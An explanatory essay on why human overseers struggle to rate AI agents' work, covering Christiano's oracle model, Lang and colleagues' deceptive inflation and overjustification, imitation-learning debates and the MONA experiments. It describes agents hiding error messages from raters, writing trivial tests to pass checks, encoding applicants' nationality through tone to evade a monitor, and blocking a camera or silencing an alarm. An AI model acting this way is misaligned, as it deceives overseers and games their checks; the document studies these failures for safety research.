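H's ignorance is easy to deal with if A can prove its work is good. In an example from Arbital, A has to fill in some of the empty squares of a Sudoku that, unlike those in newspapers, has many solutions. A's answer is good if those squares belong to some complete solution. A solves the whole puzzle and hands in part of its solution. H can solve the puzzle too, but most of its solutions will differ from A's. If one solution in 10,000 agrees with A's squares, H would have to generate about 10,000 solutions at random to find one that does.

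H could instead start from A's squares and try to complete the grid. A computer does this almost instantly on an ordinary nine-by-nine grid, so the example needs much larger grids, for which nobody knows a method that is always fast.

But H can ask for the rest of the grid by giving a high rating only if A also hands in its complete solution. On an ordinary grid, H then has to check nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes, and make sure that A hasn't changed the printed squares. A already has the solution, and revealing it can only help its rating, so H can easily get A to reveal it.

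The other example of this kind uses a *one-way function* O, which is quick to compute but which nobody knows how to reverse in practice. SHA-256, a standard one, turns any string of bits into a string of 256 bits. A's answer y is good if it is the output for some input that begins with three ones, so that y = O(111x) for some x. A can choose an x and compute y in one step. H sees what looks like 256 random bits and can't tell whether such an x exists. If H gives every string the same rating, A has no reason to do the task. As before, A can give H the x, and H can compute O(111x) once and compare the result with y.

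### When only faults have short proofs

In the reverse of the last task, y is good if it is *not* equal to O(111x) for any x of up to 100 bits. A can produce a good y by tossing a coin 256 times, since the chance of hitting a forbidden string is negligible. But A can't prove to H that y is good, because a list of coin tosses looks just like the output of the function. A bad answer has a short proof, the x that produced it, but an agent that used such an x would lower its rating by revealing it.

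A could easily prove that its picture is a copy by pointing to the source, but it would have no similar way to prove that a picture is original. Pictures that might carry hidden messages raise the same difficulty, because an overseer that can't tell them from clean ones has to rate both alike. In the payment software, one refund to the wrong customer proves that the repair is faulty. Some programs come with a mathematical proof of correctness, but most don't, and a program that passes a thousand tests may still fail on the next input.

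Computer scientists make a similar distinction between two classes of problem, NP and coNP. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short proof that is quick to check, and in coNP if every "no" answer does. Most researchers believe the two classes differ, though nobody has proved it. The common remark that checking is easier than doing refers to problems in NP. It applies to an overseer who asks "does this grid solve the puzzle?" but not to one who asks "is this picture unlike every other picture?"

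A can sometimes change its method so that good work becomes provable. For the coin-tossing task, H could ask A to use a provably random procedure, such as tossing the coins in public. Arbital expresses doubt that this extends to very different problems. A commenter on the article adds that realistic tasks have many arguments on both sides, so in practice H needs a way to get A to produce the unfavourable ones. Asking A to explain itself doesn't solve this, because a good explanation may lower A's rating.

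### The oracle model

An H much more capable than A might hope to find the unfavourable arguments. Christiano tested this hope with an oracle, a black box that both parties can query but neither can look inside. Each party's capability can then be measured by the number of queries it can make.

In a version with small numbers, the input x is 10 bits long, and A must answer with a 200-bit string y. The box takes two kinds of query.

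- Given x and y, it returns 10 bits that look random but are always the same for the same pair. We say that y passes if all ten are zero.
- Given x and an 80-bit string z, it returns a string S(x, z), chosen at random from the strings that pass.

True goodness rewards passing without help from S:

$$U(y)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } y \text{ passes and } y\neq S(x,z)\text{ for every 80-bit } z,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

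An honest agent tries strings until one passes. Each string has a 1 in 2¹⁰ chance of passing, so the search takes about 1,024 queries on average. The result is almost certainly good, because about 2¹⁹⁰ strings pass and at most 2⁸⁰ of them can come from S.

H tests by querying x and y and checking whether the ten bits are zero, which takes one query. The shortcut is to pick any z and hand in S(x, z), which also takes one query. That answer always passes the test, although its true goodness is 0. If A can make only 100 queries, an honest search will pass the test about 9% of the time and the shortcut every time, so training on the test teaches A the shortcut.

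To rule out the shortcut, H would have to check all 2⁸⁰ strings z (about 1.2 × 10²⁴), which would take around 38,000 years at a trillion queries a second. An overseer allowed a trillion queries in total, roughly a billion times what honest search requires, would have less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of catching the shortcut. Studying y doesn't help, because the shortcut's strings are drawn from the same set as the honest ones and look no different. H can only estimate how often agents cheat and give every passing string the same rating. But if someone told H which z the agent had used, H could confirm it with a single query.

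The model is a worst case because the box's answers are random, so H can never dismiss many strings z at once. An art historian, by contrast, can immediately rule out most of the world's pictures, and in real tasks H's knowledge of the subject may reduce the search enormously. Still, the model shows that having a thousand or a million times A's resources does not, in general, guarantee that an overseer will know everything relevant that A knows.

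### Raters who see only part of what happened

In the oracle model, H has all the information it needs but can't work out what follows from it. Many raters don't even have all the information, because they never see part of what the agent did. For example, a user who gives a chatbot a thumbs-up usually hasn't read the web pages it read.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what training does in such cases. The agent sees the full course of events τ, while the rater sees only an observation O(τ), such as a log file. From the log, the rater forms a belief B about which course of events τ′ took place, and estimates how good it was:

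$$r(\tau)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau'\sim B(\cdot\mid O(\tau))}\,[\,U(\tau')\,].$$

In their model, the rater compares pairs of logs. The larger the apparent difference between two logs, the more often the rater prefers the better-looking one. If each course of events always produces the same log, a standard learning algorithm recovers r, up to a constant, from enough comparisons. In direct supervision H reports r outright, so the results also apply there.

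One of their examples is an assistant that installs drivers for a graphics card and can then try to install CUDA, a package for running programs on the card. The drivers are worth 1 point and CUDA a further 10, while a failed attempt at CUDA subtracts 5. The assistant can also add a few characters to its command that discard any error messages. If the installation succeeds, the log looks the same with or without them. If it fails and the messages are discarded, the log contains nothing about CUDA, as if the assistant had stopped after the drivers. Suppose the user minds a hidden failure one point more than an open one.

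The rater's *suspicion* is the probability it assigns to a hidden failure when the log doesn't mention CUDA. The table gives the averages for two cases. In the first, CUDA installs successfully half the time and suspicion is 50%. In the second, it installs successfully 10% of the time and suspicion is 90%.

| After installing the drivers, the assistant | Goodness, first case | Rating, first case | Goodness, second case | Rating, second case |
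|---|---|---|---|---|
| stops | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| tries CUDA with an ordinary log | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| tries CUDA and discards errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.86 |

In the first case, the assistant should try CUDA openly, but it gets a better rating by discarding the errors, because if the installation then fails, the rater thinks it equally likely that the assistant never tried. In the second case, CUDA will probably fail, so the assistant should stop. But the rater is suspicious enough to treat stopping as a probable cover-up, so the assistant gets the best rating by openly making an attempt that will almost certainly fail.

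Lang and colleagues call the first failure *deceptive inflation* and the second *overjustification*. They define both using two averages, how much the rater overestimates a policy's results and how much it underestimates them. A policy shows deceptive inflation if, compared with the best policy, the rater overestimates its results more and gives it a higher average rating. It shows overjustification if, compared with the best policy, the rater underestimates its results less but its true goodness is lower. Neither definition refers to the agent's intentions. Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a doctoral student who spends all of a weekly one-hour meeting going through last week's work. This leaves the supervisor better informed but the student worse off, because spending only fifteen minutes on it would have left time to plan the next step.

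A trusting rater can also do harm. In another of their examples, the assistant has installed the programming language Python and may add NumPy, a library for numerical work, which by default installs without any message. Suppose the installation works half the time, success earns 5 points and a visible failure loses 1. Trying is then worth 2 points on average, and not trying is worth 0. If the rater sees no message and assumes a 90% chance of success, an assistant that does nothing gets a rating of 4.5, while one that tries gets 1.75 on average. If the rater assumes only a 10% chance, the assistant gets its best rating by printing a long log that the user doesn't want to read.

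These examples are tiny, and Lang and colleagues ran them with a simulated rater. The behaviour changed where their formulas predicted, except in four settings of the NumPy example. This is good evidence for the formulas but little evidence of how often such failures happen in practice. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the problem in trained language models. When the raters looked mainly at outcomes, the models learned to use a forbidden source of answers almost every time.

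### When no way of rating works

In the last section, H could sometimes make up for its ignorance by stretching its ratings. Lang and colleagues give an example where no system of ratings can help. Applied to the payment software, the example gives A three options: make a proper repair, make a fake one that H can't tell from a proper one, or leave the fault alone. A proper repair fails 10% of the time, leaving the software visibly unrepaired. H wants A to attempt the proper repair.

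Let v be the rating for software that looks repaired and w the rating for software that doesn't. The fake always gets v, the proper repair gets 0.9v + 0.1w on average, and leaving the fault alone gets w. If v is larger than w, the fake gets the highest rating. If w is larger, A leaves the fault alone. If they are equal, A has no reason to prefer any of the three. H therefore can't choose values of v and w that give the proper repair a higher average rating than both alternatives.

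Lang and colleagues also asked whether the learning algorithm could correct for what the rater missed if it knew exactly what the rater believed on seeing each log. This is enough to recover the true values in the NumPy example but not in the CUDA example, where a successful installation produces the same log with or without discarded errors. The ratings therefore reveal only an average of the two values, and the rater could love or hate successes with the errors discarded and still give the same ratings. In four test settings, ordinary training led to the wrong action every time. Training that took account of the rater's beliefs led to the right one in three, though Lang and colleagues attributed one of those results to luck.

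### How a worse policy comes to look best

A single inequality covers all these failures. Write Ū(π) for the average true goodness of a policy π and r̄(π) for its average rating. The evaluation error is the difference,

$$\Delta(\pi)=\bar r(\pi)-\bar U(\pi),$$

which is positive if the rater overrates the policy. Let π* be the policy with the highest goodness and π̂ the one with the highest rating. Since no policy has a higher rating than π̂,

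$$\bar r(\hat\pi)\ge\bar r(\pi^*).$$

Each rating is the goodness plus the error, so

$$\bar U(\hat\pi)+\Delta(\hat\pi)\ge\bar U(\pi^*)+\Delta(\pi^*),$$

and moving the terms across gives

$$\Delta(\hat\pi)-\Delta(\pi^*)\ge\bar U(\pi^*)-\bar U(\hat\pi).$$

The right-hand side is the true shortfall, meaning how much worse the top-rated policy is than the best one. A worse policy can therefore look best only if evaluation error favours it over the best policy by at least this shortfall. Li and colleagues state the result in this form and credit it to Lang and colleagues, whose proof contains the steps. The result applies the last section's bound on the loss from a single choice to whole policies.

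| Example | Top-rated behaviour | True shortfall | Difference in evaluation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture | polished copy | 0.4 | 0.64 |
| CUDA, first case | discards errors | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| CUDA, second case | makes an attempt likely to fail | 3.5 | 5.4 |
| NumPy, trusting rater | does nothing | 2 | 4.75 |

The derivation doesn't depend on how H arrives at its ratings, so the inequality holds whether H is missing observations or logical facts, and whether or not it reasons well. The inequality also shows that the top-rated policy doesn't have to be overrated. In the second CUDA case, the rater is exactly right about the open attempt, which comes out on top only because the rater underrates stopping.

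The main theorem of Lang and colleagues follows almost immediately. The evaluation error is the average overestimation minus the average underestimation. If the top-rated policy is truly worse than the best policy, the left-hand side of the inequality must be positive, so the top-rated policy must have either more overestimation or less underestimation than the best policy. If the best policy isn't also rated top, the first case is deceptive inflation and the second is overjustification. Both can happen at once, as when the assistant skips NumPy.

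Lang and colleagues show that the evaluation error disappears if the rater knows the agent's exact policy and reasons perfectly about its environment. Such a rater could work out the policy's average goodness without watching anything. They call the assumption unrealistic, and even if it held, it would not be enough for the training described earlier. Suppose A paints polished originals 80% of the time and copies 20% of the time, and H knows this. H rates every picture 0.74, the exact average goodness. Because copies and originals get the same rating, the ratings give the learning algorithm no signal to make originals more likely. A would gain from giving up copying only after H had noticed the change and raised its ratings, and the algorithm's updates do not account for this.

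Li and colleagues use the inequality to set the penalty for deception. They add a monitor that reads everything the agent did, and show that honest behaviour wins if the average penalty for a dishonest policy is larger than its advantage in evaluation error. In the first CUDA case, an average penalty above 1.5 points for discarding errors would be enough. The monitor must be able to recognise the deception from the full record. It can see discarded error messages in the list of commands, but it would have as much trouble as H recognising that a picture was copied from memory.

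## Why not imitate the overseer or infer its goals instead?

Christiano considered two alternatives in 2016 and found that both suffer from the same lack of information as direct supervision, and that each has problems of its own. In both, H does the task itself and A learns from the result. A either copies H's transcripts (*imitation learning*) or pursues goals that an algorithm infers from them (*inverse reinforcement learning*). These methods might seem to help because H knows whether its own pictures are original, even though it may not be able to tell whether a picture A made was copied.

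### The block tower

Suppose the task is to stack blocks into a tower. H stacks them quickly, and its tower stays up 99% of the time. A is clumsier, so its tower always falls when A builds quickly but stands when A builds slowly.

A would learn from ratings to build slowly. If H gives 0.8 to a slowly built tower that stands and 0 to a heap of blocks, A averages 0.8 by building slowly and 0 by building quickly.

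Imitation would probably teach A to build quickly and fail. H never builds slowly, but it does knock the tower over once in a hundred attempts, and A can copy that perfectly. Christiano's *Against mimicry*, which uses a similar example, points out that many natural definitions of the best imitation favour failing every time. To see why, let A fail quickly with probability q and build slowly otherwise. The chance that A and H do the same thing in a given attempt is 0.01q, which is highest when q = 1. A standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, the KL divergence, gives the same answer:

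$$D(A\,\|\,H)=\sum_x P_A(x)\,\log\frac{P_A(x)}{P_H(x)}.$$

This is infinite if A ever builds slowly, because H gives slow building a probability of zero. If A always fails, it is log 100, or about 4.6.

Language models learn to imitate by *maximum likelihood*, which adjusts the model to make the example transcripts as probable as possible. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this corresponds to the KL divergence with the two distributions swapped. Maximum likelihood gives A no reason to build slowly either, since slow building never appears in H's transcripts and any probability A puts on it leaves less for what does appear.

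A's clumsiness stands for any reason A can't do what H does, such as being too small or having been trained on too few examples. In Christiano's programme, A must eventually fall short of H, because H improves with every cycle and A's size is limited.

### Small models with strong teachers

Developers often train small language models on the written reasoning of larger ones, a practice called distillation. *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026) describes this as the main approach to teaching small models to reason at length. Since distillation is a way of imitating a stronger system, we can use it to check whether a teacher can be too advanced for its student.

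Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, trained ten models on solutions to 7,500 mathematics problems, some with long, reflective reasoning and others short. A model with 32 billion parameters averaged 73.0 on five tests after training on the long solutions and 59.3 after training on the short ones. A 1.5-billion-parameter model did better with the short solutions, averaging 34.2 compared with 27.0 for the long ones. A 3-billion-parameter model did best when trained on a mixture of one long solution to four short ones.

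Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026), in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, reran these experiments and also tested the students before training. Most students were worse after training, whichever teacher they learned from. The team then chose reasoning tasks on which the students had much to learn, and let each teacher supply all its correct solutions. On 8 of the 11 tasks where training helped, the smallest students still tended to learn more from a smaller teacher. The same pattern appeared on only 2 of 10 tasks when the teachers differed in the length of their reasoning. Where one teacher was much more accurate than the other, its students did as well or better. These were mostly single runs on small test sets.

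Long reasoning doesn't always make a teacher harder to learn from. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) compared two equally accurate teachers, one of which had learned to keep its reasoning short. The student scored 56.88 with that teacher and 58.96 with the other. So students sometimes learn less from a teacher whose methods they can't follow, but the effect here is far smaller than in the block tower example, where imitation makes A fail every time.

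### Meeting halfway

H could build slowly on purpose so that A can copy H. But H would need to know what A can do, and finding a method within A's abilities may be much harder than doing the task.

Christiano's *Mimicry and meeting halfway* proposes a way for H to find out. H and A both attempt the task, and a third system, the *discriminator*, guesses who produced each attempt. Each tries to pass for the other, but H must always complete the task. In the block tower example, the discriminator soon learns that H's towers go up quickly and stay standing. H slows down to fool it, which gives A a working method it can copy. Neither A nor the discriminator is rewarded for effects in the world, which makes an elaborate harmful plan less likely.

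The method can teach A a task only if H and A can both complete it in ways the discriminator can't tell apart. If H can only walk and A can only crawl, A learns nothing, although both can move. H also has to understand what the discriminator is reacting to, which may require a discriminator that explains its guesses. Christiano wasn't sure that any of this would work. *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* suggests that some of it may happen informally anyway, when researchers choose which tasks to demonstrate. The mixture of long and short solutions in the experiment by Li, Yue and colleagues is also a compromise between what the teacher does best and what the student can learn.

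### Telling A's work from H's

Meeting halfway assumes that the discriminator can distinguish success from failure, which it can't do when the task is to draw an original picture. The discriminator is no better than H at spotting a copy, so A can pass for H by copying an existing picture.

Under direct supervision, one possible remedy is for H to ask to see how A made the picture. If A looked at a particular painting, someone can tell H which one. A discriminator can't use this remedy, because seeing A's internal computations would immediately reveal that the picture is A's. Christiano concluded that the problem is even harder to solve for imitation than for direct supervision.

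His argument applies to imitation with a discriminator, which was the most plausible method in 2016. Language models learn to imitate by maximum likelihood, which has an advantage here because it scores A on the probability A assigned to an original picture by H, rather than on the pictures A makes. An agent that only alters existing pictures gives H's new picture almost no probability, so it scores poorly without anyone having to recognise a copy.

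The advantage shrinks when A can't draw as well as H. Suppose H's originals are polished, and A can manage only a polished copy or a plain original. H's transcripts contain neither, so A can't learn from them which one H would prefer. If A picks whichever looks more like H's work, it may well pick the copy.

### Inferring what H wants

Inverse reinforcement learning seems to avoid this, because A learns the purpose of the tower and can then pursue it in its own way. One common version assumes that H is more likely to behave in ways that earn a higher reward, and looks for the reward function that best explains what H did.

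The difficulty is that H is too good. Suppose H always builds towers that are as tall and as stable as possible, scoring 1 on both. A can build a tall, wobbly tower (height 1, stability 0.4) or a short, firm one (height 0.5, stability 1). Let w be the importance of height, so that the reward is

$$R=w\times\text{height}+(1-w)\times\text{stability}.$$

A should build the tall tower if w is above about 0.55 and the short one if it is below. But H's tower gets the maximum reward of 1 for every w between 0 and 1, so A can't learn which tower to build by watching H. A would learn more from an H that sometimes had to give up height for stability.

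If H told A what it prefers, the algorithm would need a model of how H's statements relate to H's goals, which nobody can observe directly. Building that model is much more complicated than fitting a reward function to behaviour.

Even if the inference succeeds, it usually produces a function that takes a transcript and returns a number. That function is a direct supervisor, so everything in the previous two sections applies to it. Christiano considered this the more serious problem with inferring goals.

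He allowed one exception. The reward could apply to possible worlds instead of transcripts, so that A chooses the action with the highest

$$\mathbb{E}[\,R(\text{world})\mid a,\,I_A\,],$$

where $I_A$ is again everything A knows. Suppose R is low in any world where the picture is a copy. A knows that it copied, so A itself expects a low reward, and it doesn't matter whether H could ever find out. Nothing in the formula depends on H's knowledge at the time of rating.

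However, A then needs an explicit model of the world, a way to use that model to choose actions, and a connection between the model and the terms in which R is written, such as "copy". A neural network that learns from rewards which actions to take may not contain any of these in a usable form. Christiano didn't know whether these requirements would be compatible with the most effective ways of training agents, and developers are unlikely to adopt an approach that forces them to use weaker agents.

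### The dispute over imitation

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who wrote the *Alignment Newsletter*, found Christiano's objections to imitation and inverse reinforcement learning quite strong, since they hold even when H is smarter than A. He thought direct supervision, combined with semi-supervised learning and work on robustness, was the most likely way to solve the reward engineering problem. He also thought the gap in information between H and A was the strongest argument for being able to see inside A. But he left open whether the reward engineering problem needs to be solved, since an approach that trained A without a reward would avoid it.

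Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, preferred imitation because he thought it was safer. He compared two versions of amplification, in which the overseer is a person assisted by the model. If the model learns to imitate this overseer perfectly, the result is equivalent to a large number of people consulting one another, and we can at least reason about what such a group would do. If the model learns to maximise the overseer's approval, the result contains many models each trying to win approval, possibly by deception. Hubinger granted that the second version might perform better, because people often recognise good ideas that they couldn't have produced. But perfect imitation requires unlimited data and an unlimited model, and the block tower objection applies when these are limited.

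Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, asked what reinforcement learning would add. People normally use it when they have no one to demonstrate the task, when ratings are easier to get than demonstrations, or when they want to surpass the demonstrator. None of these reasons seemed to apply if H could already do the task at the level A was supposed to reach. Training on ratings also favours whatever H overrates. For the block tower, he suggested that H could adjust its demonstrations by trial and error, as a teacher does with a child.

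Christiano replied that H's weaknesses need fixing in any case, because a useful system has to search many possible actions for the one with the best score, and this search would find the same weaknesses. Dai answered that an overseer can design each search to suit the situation and avoid dangerous candidates, while a training algorithm searches blindly. They disagree mainly about whether imitation can perform as well as direct supervision. Christiano expects it to perform considerably worse, and thinks that rewarding an action according to H's opinion of it, regardless of what happens afterwards, is roughly as safe as imitation.

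In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue that an AI trained to imitate humans probably wouldn't cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few who did would accept human extinction. A system that did both would be an extremely poor imitation of any human, and an advanced imitator should be a good one. Cohen and Hutter also rebut six counterarguments, most of which involve some part of the imitator taking over its behaviour. Their conclusion is compatible with the block tower example, where a failed imitation of a builder produces only a heap of blocks. It doesn't extend to a model that is later trained for high ratings.

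### Imitation first, then ratings

Most language models now go through both kinds of training, first learning to predict human writing and then learning from rewards. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) asked why the second stage helps, given that a reward model can't contain more information than the preferences it was trained on. They found most support for the explanation that judging an answer is often simpler than producing one. A simple judge is easy to learn, and reinforcement learning then only has to search among policies that are best according to some simple judge. This partly answers Dai, although the paper compared reinforcement learning with maximum likelihood on the same data, not with imitation of a stronger agent.

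The first stage also changes the block tower. Suppose A has learned from thousands of builders instead of only H, and so builds slowly 2% of the time. Ratings can now make those attempts more common. Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward, β times the KL divergence between the new policy π and the imitating policy π₀. The best policy is then

$$\pi(a)\;\propto\;\pi_0(a)\,e^{\,r(a)/\beta}.$$

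With β = 0.1 and the ratings given earlier, the probability of slow building rises from 2% to 98%. If A had learned only from H, π₀ would be zero for slow building, and no rating could raise it.

The same calculation applies to the agent that can make a polished copy, which H rates 0.74, or a plain original, which H rates 0.5. If the agent copies 2% of the time after imitation, training on H's ratings raises this to 18%, even though the copies are worse. Halving β raises it to 71%. A large β would keep copying rare, but it would also limit improvements that H rates correctly.

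## Should the overseer reward only what it understands?

H could deal with copied pictures by giving a low rating to anything it can't vouch for. Wei Dai urged Christiano to adopt a more general rule, under which H should give a low rating to any action if it can't see what is good about it. A then has no reason to propose such actions. The rule also stops A from doing anything better than H can appreciate. Dai thought this limit was acceptable because each cycle of Christiano's programme produces a more capable H.

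### Actions that work for reasons nobody can give

Christiano replied that some actions have good results for reasons that are very hard to discover, and that intelligent behaviour probably depends a good deal on such actions. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone explained how it relieves pain. An overseer that rewards only what it understands would never let A use a remedy like this. Waiting for a smarter H may not help, because by the time H can follow the reason for one such action, A will have found others that work for still more complicated reasons. The rule therefore reduces *competitiveness*, meaning that an agent trained under it performs worse than one trained without it.

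Dai answered that H doesn't need to be able to explain an action to approve it, as long as H can see from experience that it works. Christiano replied that A may again know something that H doesn't, such as why an action that seemed to work was bad. Dai suspected that the problem was memory, since training has built the lessons of every past episode into A, while H reads each transcript with no memory of earlier ones. H could study the records of those episodes too. Christiano agreed that this gives some hope, but H might still miss patterns that training has built into A.

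The rule is also hard to state. Every action has some consequences that H understands and others that it doesn't. H may see exactly how an edit to the payment software corrects the refunds and have no idea that it will also slow down the monthly accounts. Christiano saw no way to sort actions by whether H understands their consequences. In practice H has to decide how much to deduct from an action's rating for its doubts.

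### How suspicious should H be?

In the picture example, a polished original is worth 0.9, a plain original 0.5 and a polished copy 0.1. Let s be H's suspicion, the probability it gives to a polished picture being a copy. Its honest rating for polish is then

$$0.9(1-s)+0.1s=0.9-0.8s.$$

If H raises s from 20% to 60%, the rating for a polished picture falls from 0.74 to 0.42. An agent that copies well but paints badly now does better with a plain original, which gets 0.5, so it stops copying. But an agent that can paint a polished original also gets only 0.42 for it, so it switches to plain pictures too. The break-even suspicion is 50%, where 0.9 − 0.8s equals 0.5.

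| H's suspicion | Rating for polish | An agent that copies well but paints badly | An agent that paints well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.74 | makes a copy worth 0.1 | makes an original worth 0.9 |
| 50% | 0.50 | has no preference | has no preference |
| 60% | 0.42 | makes a plain original worth 0.5 | makes a plain original worth 0.5 |

No value of s gets the best work from both agents, because H gives the same rating to the copy and the polished original. Raising s above 50% gains 0.4 for every copier and loses 0.4 for every good painter, so it helps only if copiers outnumber good painters. Raising it further gains nothing, since a suspicion of 51% deters copiers as well as 100% does.

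High suspicion also tends to last, because once H's suspicion passes 50%, agents stop making polished pictures and H no longer sees any that might change its mind. If the copiers later learned to paint, H would have no way of finding out.

The loss from the rule depends on the quality of the alternatives H understands. If a plain original were worth 0.8, the break-even suspicion would be 12.5%, and a good painter who switched to plain pictures would lose only 0.1. If a plain original were worth 0.2, H would need a suspicion of 87.5% to stop the copying, and the painter would lose 0.7.

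### Foresight and hindsight

Dai had assumed that H would approve an action only if H itself expected good results from it. He took this from Christiano's earlier proposal for an *approval-directed agent*, which estimates how highly H would rate each action if H considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. Christiano conceded that this agent might not be optimal, because some decisions have consequences that H would like but could not have anticipated. An advantage of the design is that H needs to know only what A knows. If a diamond is in one of two boxes and A has no idea which, H can rate A's choice without knowing where the diamond is.

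We can call this *rating by foresight*. In *rating by hindsight*, H waits for the results and scores what it observes. Hindsight gives H more evidence, and Christiano suggested showing H the early results of an action, but A's action can affect what H observes.

Suppose A must defend a company's network, which has a 20% chance of a break-in this month. The outcome is worth 1 if no attacker gets in and 0 otherwise. H has an alarm that normally reports every break-in. In hindsight, H gives A a rating of 1 if the alarm stayed silent and 0 if it went off. A has four options, two of which are obscure changes to the settings that look pointless to H.

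| A's action | Chance of a break-in | True goodness | Average hindsight rating | Foresight rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| does nothing | 20% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| repairs a weak server | 5% | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| changes a setting that silences the alarm | 20% | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| changes a setting that blocks nearly all attacks | 1% | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.80 |

When H rates in hindsight, A learns to silence the alarm, which leaves the network as exposed as before. With foresight, A learns to repair the server. This works even if H doesn't recognise the sabotage, as long as it sees no reason to expect any good from it. But H sees no good in the best option either, so A never learns to use it, and the network is worse off by 0.04, compared with 0.19 under hindsight. An overseer rating in hindsight could become suspicious of silence, but then it would have to decide how suspicious to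 be, as with the pictures.

Much of H's foresight comes from experience. Suppose H has records of many networks that used the alarm-silencing setting, and none of them ever reported a break-in. H will then forecast a result of 1.00 and reward the setting without waiting to see what happens this time. Christiano made this point against his own earlier design. Reasoning that "things like this have worked before" is too useful to give up, but an overseer that relies on it can end up rewarding the appearance of safety even if it never looks at the results of the action it is rating.

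Dai objected that H could make the same mistake without any agent. A person with an imperfect detector might try various defences, hit on one that happens to fool the detector, and use it everywhere. This is true, but a person makes far fewer attempts. Suppose one defence in 10,000 fools the detector. Someone who tries 20 at random has a 0.2% chance of finding one, while a training run that tries 100,000 is almost certain to. Christiano similarly answered that people who reach a sophisticated decision themselves usually know why it should work, unless they were lucky or ran a very powerful search, which is dangerous for the same reason as training.

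### MONA

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA* ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), turned foresight rating into a training method and tested it at Google DeepMind. They wanted to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent gets a high total reward through an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps, none of which would be enough alone. For example, an agent might silence an alarm to collect good reports later.

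Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses the action at step t to maximise the expected sum of this reward and all later ones,

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r_t+\gamma r_{t+1}+\gamma^2 r_{t+2}+\dots\,],$$

where γ is a number up to 1 that can make later rewards count for less. MONA chooses it to maximise only

$$r^I_t+r^A_t.$$

Here $r^I_t$ is the immediate reward from the environment, and $r^A_t$ is H's approval, which is H's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. To train a neural network this way, the developers record an episode, cut it into single steps, add the approval to each step's reward, and apply the usual update as though each step were a complete episode. H must not base its approval on what the action led to. A can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that H expects to be useful.

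### The three test environments

In the first environment, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, writes ten tests for a programming problem and then writes code to pass them. An AI judge checks that each test is valid and correct but ignores whether the tests cover the problem. The judge's score counts for a tenth as much as the share of tests that the code passes. If the model writes ten good tests and its code passes seven, it gets 0.1 + 0.7 = 0.8, ignoring some small penalties. If it writes the same trivial test ten times, it can get 0.1 + 1 = 1.1. Ordinary training passes the reward for the code back to the step that wrote the tests, which favours trivial tests. Under MONA, the test-writing step gets 0.1 either way.

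The agents behaved as this predicts. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent typically repeated one trivial test ten times. When asked to sort a list, for instance, it wrote tests using only an already sorted list, and its program returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent got a lower reward in training but wrote better code, judged by tests that neither agent had seen. Both agents had the same judge and tried the trick during training, but MONA didn't reinforce it. The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer because it was otherwise so good at these problems that it had too little room to improve, and they think this instruction affected what it explored.

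The second environment tests whether A can hide information from a monitor. A summarises a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects the loan from the summary alone. In the invented data, the applicant's income and expenses predict the rewarded decision 70% of the time, and nationality predicts it every time. A right decision scores 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The ordinary agent scored well above this, while the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. The agent had learned to describe the same finances more gloomily for English applicants than for Welsh ones, and to use the tone to decide. When the researchers swapped only the nationalities, the ordinary agent's score fell sharply. The MONA agent scored about 0.4 with or without the swap.

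The monitor may not have taught the ordinary agent to hide what it was doing. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, and the agent still conveyed it through tone. They suspect the model was already disinclined to mention nationality before this training began.

The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a four-by-four grid in which A should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but A can block the camera with one box and then push in both, earning twice the reward. The researchers varied A's *horizon*, the number of steps over which it maximises reward. A pushed in a single box, as intended, when the horizon was one step, but blocked the camera when the horizon was long. MONA also stopped an agent that started out always blocking the camera from doing so, which shows that it does more than keep the agent from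 discovering the trick.

In the grid, H's approval was based on the value of each position under a policy that already solves the task as intended. H therefore knew the right answer, which made this an easy test for MONA. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, A needed a longer horizon to do the task reliably. Even with large errors, though, there was a horizon at which A mostly succeeded without blocking the camera.

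Another environment, in which two agents bid against each other in auctions, gave no clear result. The researchers expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents explored this but settled on honest bidding, as they did under MONA.

### When the approval looks at outcomes

In the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues also tested an approval that included hindsight. They gave A's summary to a separate copy of the model that was no longer learning, let that copy make the loan decision, and used the result as the approval. A couldn't coordinate with its own later behaviour in this setup, but it soon learned to write summaries whose tone steered the copy towards the rewarded decision, and nationality again affected the loans.

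A more powerful forecaster can cause the same problem. Suppose H asks a prediction market how well each summary will turn out. Traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high score, without mentioning that nobody wanted the score to be earned that way. H would then approve the summary. A better forecast therefore helps only if it predicts U, and it makes the rating worse if it predicts a measured result that A can manipulate.

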